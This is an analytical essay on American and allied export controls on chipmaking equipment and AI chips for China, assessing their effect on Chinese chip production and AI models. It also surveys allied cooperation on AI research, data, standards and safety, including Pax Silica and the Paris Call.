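The United States got the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of the chipmaking machines it cared about most. The Netherlands keeps EUV machines out of China, and in June 2023 it introduced a licence requirement for other advanced chipmaking equipment that was not on any international control list. Japan placed licence requirements on 23 types of equipment that year. The Dutch government has tightened its controls several times since (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). These were real concessions, made despite Chinese threats. China's ambassador to the Netherlands had warned that his country "won't just swallow this".

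The concessions came late enough for Chinese chipmakers to prepare. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, which covers events up to late 2023, describes their "shopping spree" for Dutch and Japanese machines before the new controls took full effect. Chinese companies were also buying American tools under licences, which one observer complained the United States was granting "like they're candy", so allied delay was only part of the problem.

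Allied law explains some of the gap between American and allied controls. CSIS surveyed allied laws in early 2025 and found no ally with a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. Japan's list of restricted foreign organisations covers only those linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. The EU and its members have no such list, so they have to use sanctions law to restrict a named company. An allied company may also be able to keep trading with China through a subsidiary abroad, because its government's controls do not apply outside the country.

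Allies can still do a good deal under existing law. The Dutch government relied on an article of the EU's export control regulation that lets member states restrict unlisted goods on public security grounds. Japan used a 1949 trade law. CSIS concludes that missing legal powers alone cannot explain the difference, and that willingness and the capacity to enforce also matter. This seems right, because the governments that most wanted to act found a legal basis.

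South Korea and Taiwan, whose cooperation Initiative 3 needed on chip sales, have moved less uniformly. Both apply the international control lists and can restrict named foreign buyers. At the time of the CSIS survey, the United States had publicly used this kind of power against Chinese AI or chip companies, but no ally had. Taiwan did so in June 2025, when it added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to its control list. CSIS also found that no ally controlled advanced chips for China as a whole, with Taiwan the only partial exception. South Korea has no comparable ban, although American rules reach many of the chips and machines it makes.

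Pressure has produced some of this cooperation, and the MATCH Act is a test of how much more it can produce. Negotiators have softened the bill's servicing provisions, so that ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban. The Dutch still object. Stan reports that their trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament he would ask the American government not to enforce the bill if it passed. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise", according to Chen (2026), *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that relays Reuters.

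The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that there was no leakage under the European ones, Xinhua reports. He may be right that no equipment left in breach of the controls, since much of the equipment that caused concern left Europe legally before they applied. ASML still has a large business in China to protect. It expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from there, up from the 15 percent given in Khan's 2019 paper, even though it cannot sell its best machines to China.

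A dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia made the harm to allies much more visible. Nexperia makes cheap, ordinary chips for cars and belongs to the Chinese group Wingtech, which the United States put on the Entity List in December 2024. In September 2025 BIS extended the same restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one. The Dutch government responded by taking control of Nexperia's Dutch operations under Cold War emergency powers. China then blocked exports of Nexperia's chips, more than 70 percent of which pass through China for assembly, testing or packaging. By late October Volvo and Volkswagen were warning that factories might close.

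China and the United States settled the immediate crisis between themselves. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce that delayed the ownership rule for a year, China eased its restrictions, and the Netherlands later reversed its takeover. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure, but Tan cites court documents in which Dutch officials told Nexperia it might avoid the American restrictions if it removed its Chinese chief executive.

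Tan concludes that allies who are harmed by American decisions without being consulted will eventually stop cooperating. The episode partly supports this. The United States warned Dutch officials about the rule in advance but offered no joint plan for Chinese retaliation, and European carmakers suffered as a result. The case concerned ordinary chips and a rule about ownership, so it is weak evidence against an agreement limited to advanced machines, but it gives allied governments a practical reason to want a say before American rules change.

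### Effect on China's chips

In 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre chip that SMIC had reportedly made with DUV machines. Khan's 90-nanometre forecast, which the chip appears to contradict, assumed that the Netherlands, Japan and the United States would withhold more machines than they did. SMIC had both ASML's DUV machines and advanced American tools. Its chip is therefore better evidence of the effect of late and partial controls than of what complete ones would have done.

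The lack of EUV machines still makes advanced production harder. A factory with only DUV machines has to print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and tends to lower the yield (the share of chips that work). CSIS expected the Dutch ban to keep China from making chips at 2 and 3 nanometres. It also quoted Burn Lin, a former vice president of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, who thought SMIC could reach 5 nanometres with the equipment it had, though with lower yields and higher costs. Chinese state funding can cover a factory's losses but cannot raise its yield. Chinese AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce worldwide and which the United States has restricted for China since December 2024.

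China is also trying to build its own lithography machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, in a programme that Huawei helps to coordinate. The prototype generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip, which the government was aiming for by 2028. That date falls within the decade in which Khan thought China was very unlikely to develop a competitive lithography industry. Even if China meets the target, a machine that makes some working chips would still be far from one that a factory can run profitably every day.

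### Chips from abroad, and AI models

American chips have continued to reach China despite the controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached the country, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of its work. That would be about a million chips if each drew 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to a Senate committee on 3 December that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

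Chinese developers could also rent computing power. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled after the November rule. If much of that was for Chinese customers, the rule closed a very large gap, but only after four years. Chinese developers may now train their models at home and run the finished ones overseas.

These numbers support the criticism that enforcement was poor. They also suggest that Chinese companies could not get enough good chips at home, since they would have had little reason to smuggle Nvidia's chips or rent them in other countries if domestic ones had been as good and as plentiful. The $2.4 billion of Hopper sales in a single quarter suggests the same, because those chips were already a generation old.

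The best evidence for critics of the controls is the quality of Chinese AI models. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that the United States was "a couple years ahead" and would not let China catch up. By December 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind the strongest American ones. If the controls were meant to preserve a lead of years in model quality, they failed.

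The controls may still have limited how much AI China can use. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia H800 chips, which the United States did not restrict until October 2023, and reportedly trained an earlier model on A100 chips stockpiled before the first controls. CSIS cites DeepSeek as an example of China remaining competitive, but DeepSeek relied on American chips bought before the United States restricted them. A company can train one excellent model with a limited stock of chips, but it needs far more to run many experiments at once and serve hundreds of millions of users, so comparing the best models does not show how much AI each country can use.

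No one can observe what China would have done without the controls. China set up its main state chip fund in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rules, so some of its later progress would have happened anyway. The controls probably increased state spending and gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. But they also took away machines and chips that would have made those companies more productive. Figures on Chinese output show only the combined result of these opposing effects.

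No other country is a good comparison for China, because none has its size, state funding and chip industry without facing the same restrictions. The rules also kept changing, with stockpiling before each change and smuggling after it, so there was never a long period of steady and complete denial to study. CSIS called the idea that the United States and its allies could significantly slow China's chip industry "a hypothesis—nothing more". Later evidence makes it more likely that China has had fewer and more expensive AI chips than it would have had with free trade. It doesn't settle whether the controls will leave China's own chip industry weaker in ten years, which was the harder part of Khan's forecast.

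## Allied cooperation on research, data and standards

Seven of the ten initiatives in *Agile Alliances* involve sharing data, research, people and technical standards among allies rather than keeping anything from China. This is a much smaller sacrifice for a government than giving up export sales. Nearly 90 percent of the officials CSET surveyed in 2019 were interested in sharing more data with the United States, and all of them were very or extremely interested in coordinating norms and standards for AI, but few expected their countries to tighten rules on chipmaking equipment. Officials can express interest in a questionnaire without committing to anything, so what governments did afterwards is better evidence of how much they wanted to cooperate.

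### The seven initiatives

Initiative 4 covers government data that "Agile Alliances" calls non-sensitive, such as weather records, disease statistics and video from self-driving cars. Allies would agree on how to label, store and exchange it. The United States, the United Kingdom and France were already working together to predict when the C-130J transport aircraft would need maintenance, and "Agile Alliances" suggested adding more aircraft and countries. An EU official told Imbrie and colleagues that the EU would probably share quite a lot, provided there were rules and someone enforced them.

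The label "non-sensitive" doesn't fit some of this data well. More than half of the responding countries were willing to share medical images, which are sensitive unless the patients' identities have been removed. "Agile Alliances" also wrongly states that all six optimal partners fall under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Japan and New Zealand have their own privacy laws. The EU accepts those laws as adequate, which lets European data flow to both countries but doesn't determine what anyone may send to the United States.

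Initiative 5, privacy-preserving machine learning, could ease this problem. In federated learning, each organisation trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server. The server combines these into a new version and sends it back, so the raw data never leaves its owner. The changes can still reveal something about the data, which is one reason "Agile Alliances" also recommended that allies fund work on homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data without decrypting it.

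"Agile Alliances" proposes that allies test AI for military systems against common benchmarks, using the same training and testing data. Software developers from several countries would work in joint teams, and the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada might buy cloud computing in bulk. The US National Science Foundation and its foreign counterparts would issue matching calls for research proposals, for example on ways to verify control systems whose failure could kill people. Exchanges and workshops would spread talent. Allies compete for the same researchers, but "Agile Alliances" expects a country that loses one to an ally to keep some benefit through that person's contacts.

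The standards initiative would build on the AI principles adopted in 2019 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies. Allies would agree on how to test AI systems and might eventually form a common market for companies that met their standards. Even for this initiative, one of the report's metrics for choosing partners was a restriction, namely whether a country had banned products from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Four of the six countries it chose had not.

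Initiative 10 would help developing countries build digital networks without depending on China, whose products are often cheaper. Among allies, officials from Colombia and the Czech Republic tended to put cost ahead of privacy in international technology agreements, while those from Germany, Australia and the EU put privacy first. A network that protected privacy but cost more would therefore need subsidies. One of the paper's models was a university programme run by USAID, the American aid agency that the Trump administration closed in 2025.

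### What governments built

Governments have paid for a small amount of joint research. The Global Partnership on AI began in June 2020 with 15 members, including the United States. Canada and France funded expert centres in Montreal and Paris to run its projects, and the OECD hosted its secretariat. In July 2024 its members merged it with the OECD's AI work, which brought the partnership's membership to 44 countries.

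The EU-US Trade and Technology Council, set up in 2021, came closer to what *Agile Alliances* proposed for data. In January 2023 the two sides agreed to develop joint AI models for weather forecasting, emergency response, health care, electricity grids and farming, while keeping each side's data in its own territory. They also published common definitions of 65 AI terms. The council's sixth meeting, in April 2024, was its last before the US administration changed. Separately, the United States and the United Kingdom ran prize challenges in 2022 and 2023, worth about $1.6 million in total, for teams that used privacy-preserving methods to detect financial crime or forecast infections.

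The most useful work on testing has come from a network of government institutes. Nine countries and the European Commission launched it in San Francisco in November 2024, according to the founding statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). It later dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States is still a member. The network completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Such guidance gives institutes a common method, but developers don't have to follow it.

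Formal standards have mostly come from outside allied groups. *Agile Alliances* listed a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission among its forums. In December 2023 the two organisations published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, which auditors can use to certify companies. The committee first met in Beijing in 2018, and an American body runs its secretariat. China is a member, so rivals can evidently write technical standards together, at least on management procedures.

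The largest new grouping is Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on the supply chains behind AI. The State Department announced it in December 2025 with eleven signatories, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. The EU joined in June 2026 (European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026)). Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. He reports complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and missing Canada and Mexico, but still thinks it is well placed. Canada's absence is odd given that CSET considered it an optimal partner for six of the ten initiatives.

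IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reports that Pax Silica has $50 million in American foreign assistance, a platform called Pax Pass to speed the movement of AI supply-chain products, and a training programme with Stanford University. There are also plans for a technology hub in the Philippines about the size of 3,000 football fields. Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of people there have protested against it. Imbrie and colleagues had wanted developing countries to make "sovereign and democratically accountable decisions" about AI, and protests on that scale suggest that many Filipinos do not feel they were consulted.

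On 15 November 2026, ten Pax Silica countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which moves the partnership closer to export controls. They agreed on a framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and called for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect them. The Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) also lists five proposed working groups, on subjects such as supply chains and security. Each government would still enforce its own policies, whereas CoCom's members applied a common list. Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines used to produce them, did not sign.

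The Paris Call, which President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026, covers the safety of the most capable AI models. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, including France and Canada, and ten companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI. The signatories promised to work towards common testing methods, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promised to build ways to shut down their models, including during training.

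Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA criticized the Paris Call as too weak. The complaint is fair, because the signatories set no shared limits on risk and developers need to support outside testing only "where appropriate". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

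The table shows how membership of these groups overlaps.

| | Testing network | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Netherlands | Through the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Germany | Through the EU | Yes | No | No |
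| Taiwan | No | Yes | No | No |
| Canada | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The United Kingdom and Japan, the partners CSET chose most often, are the only countries in all four. CSET was right that different tasks would attract different groups. It did not foresee that allies would sign a major declaration on AI safety without the United States, which it had wanted to lead on standards.

### The dispute over a democratic bloc

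Some supporters of an allied bloc want to combine sharing with restrictions. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes that members regulate their own most capable AI systems, share the benefits of AI, and keep high-risk systems from non-members. Export controls would be one way to do the last of these. The shared benefits might be cheap access to AI models, computing power to run them, or cash, and would compensate members for the burdens of the other two commitments.

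O'Keefe compares the restrictive part of his plan to CoCom, and suggests that members might want procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of the more powerful among them. After the American decisions on the H20 and H200 chips, allied governments have good reason to want such procedures. The US National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created, also combined cooperation with restrictions in its 2021 final report. It recommended that allies form a coalition to develop new technologies, and urged the United States to agree with the Netherlands and Japan to refuse licences for exporting advanced lithography machines to China.

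The countries that benefit from this bargain may not be the ones that bear its costs. O'Keefe wants the benefits to go especially to poorer members, but the countries that lose sales under chip controls are rich suppliers such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. CoCom had less of this problem because the western European governments that gave up Soviet trade also received American aid. Pax Silica's $50 million is less than the price of one EUV machine, so it could hardly compensate ASML, let alone a whole country. The Dutch might value a say over American rules more than money.

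The benefits of membership also have to be hard to keep after leaving. O'Keefe warns that a country could take chips or a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and then leave the agreement. Access to a model running in another member's data centre would be safer for the bloc because the other members could cut it off, but that risk would make the access less attractive to a country worried about dependence.

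Critics object that a bloc intensifies the rivalry it is supposed to manage. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" in the name of security. That objection is to be expected from a Chinese state newspaper, but two Cambridge researchers, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, had raised a related concern in 2018. They argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that describing AI development as a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. In a 2020 paper on cooperation between East Asia and the West, ÓhÉigeartaigh and other colleagues argued that countries can agree on practical matters without sharing the same values, which is a good argument against making democracy a condition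 for cooperating on safety.

*Agile Alliances* proposes talks with Chinese experts to define common standards for the robustness of AI systems, meaning how reliably they work in unfamiliar conditions. It also suggests low-stakes joint projects, such as summarising each country's research on AI safety, and unofficial talks on particular problems. These are sensible places to start because they require little trust and need not involve sharing sensitive technology. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join his scheme.

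Restrictions have not ruled out all agreement with China. In November 2023, about two weeks after the United States tightened its chip controls, both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks. The declaration was only a statement of shared concern, however, and China is not in the testing network that followed a year later. Nobody has shown whether China's absence is due mainly to the chip controls, the allies' preference for working among themselves or its own reluctance.

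How American officials describe a bloc's purpose may matter as much as who belongs to it. Allied officials had already complained to CSET about the American desire to "win". Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, has since repeated President Trump's promise that "we will win the AI race" in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, and said that American-led systems should be the global default. An ally can want safe AI and secure supplies of chips without wanting American-led systems to be the default. Pax Silica also isn't a bloc of democracies, since Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration.
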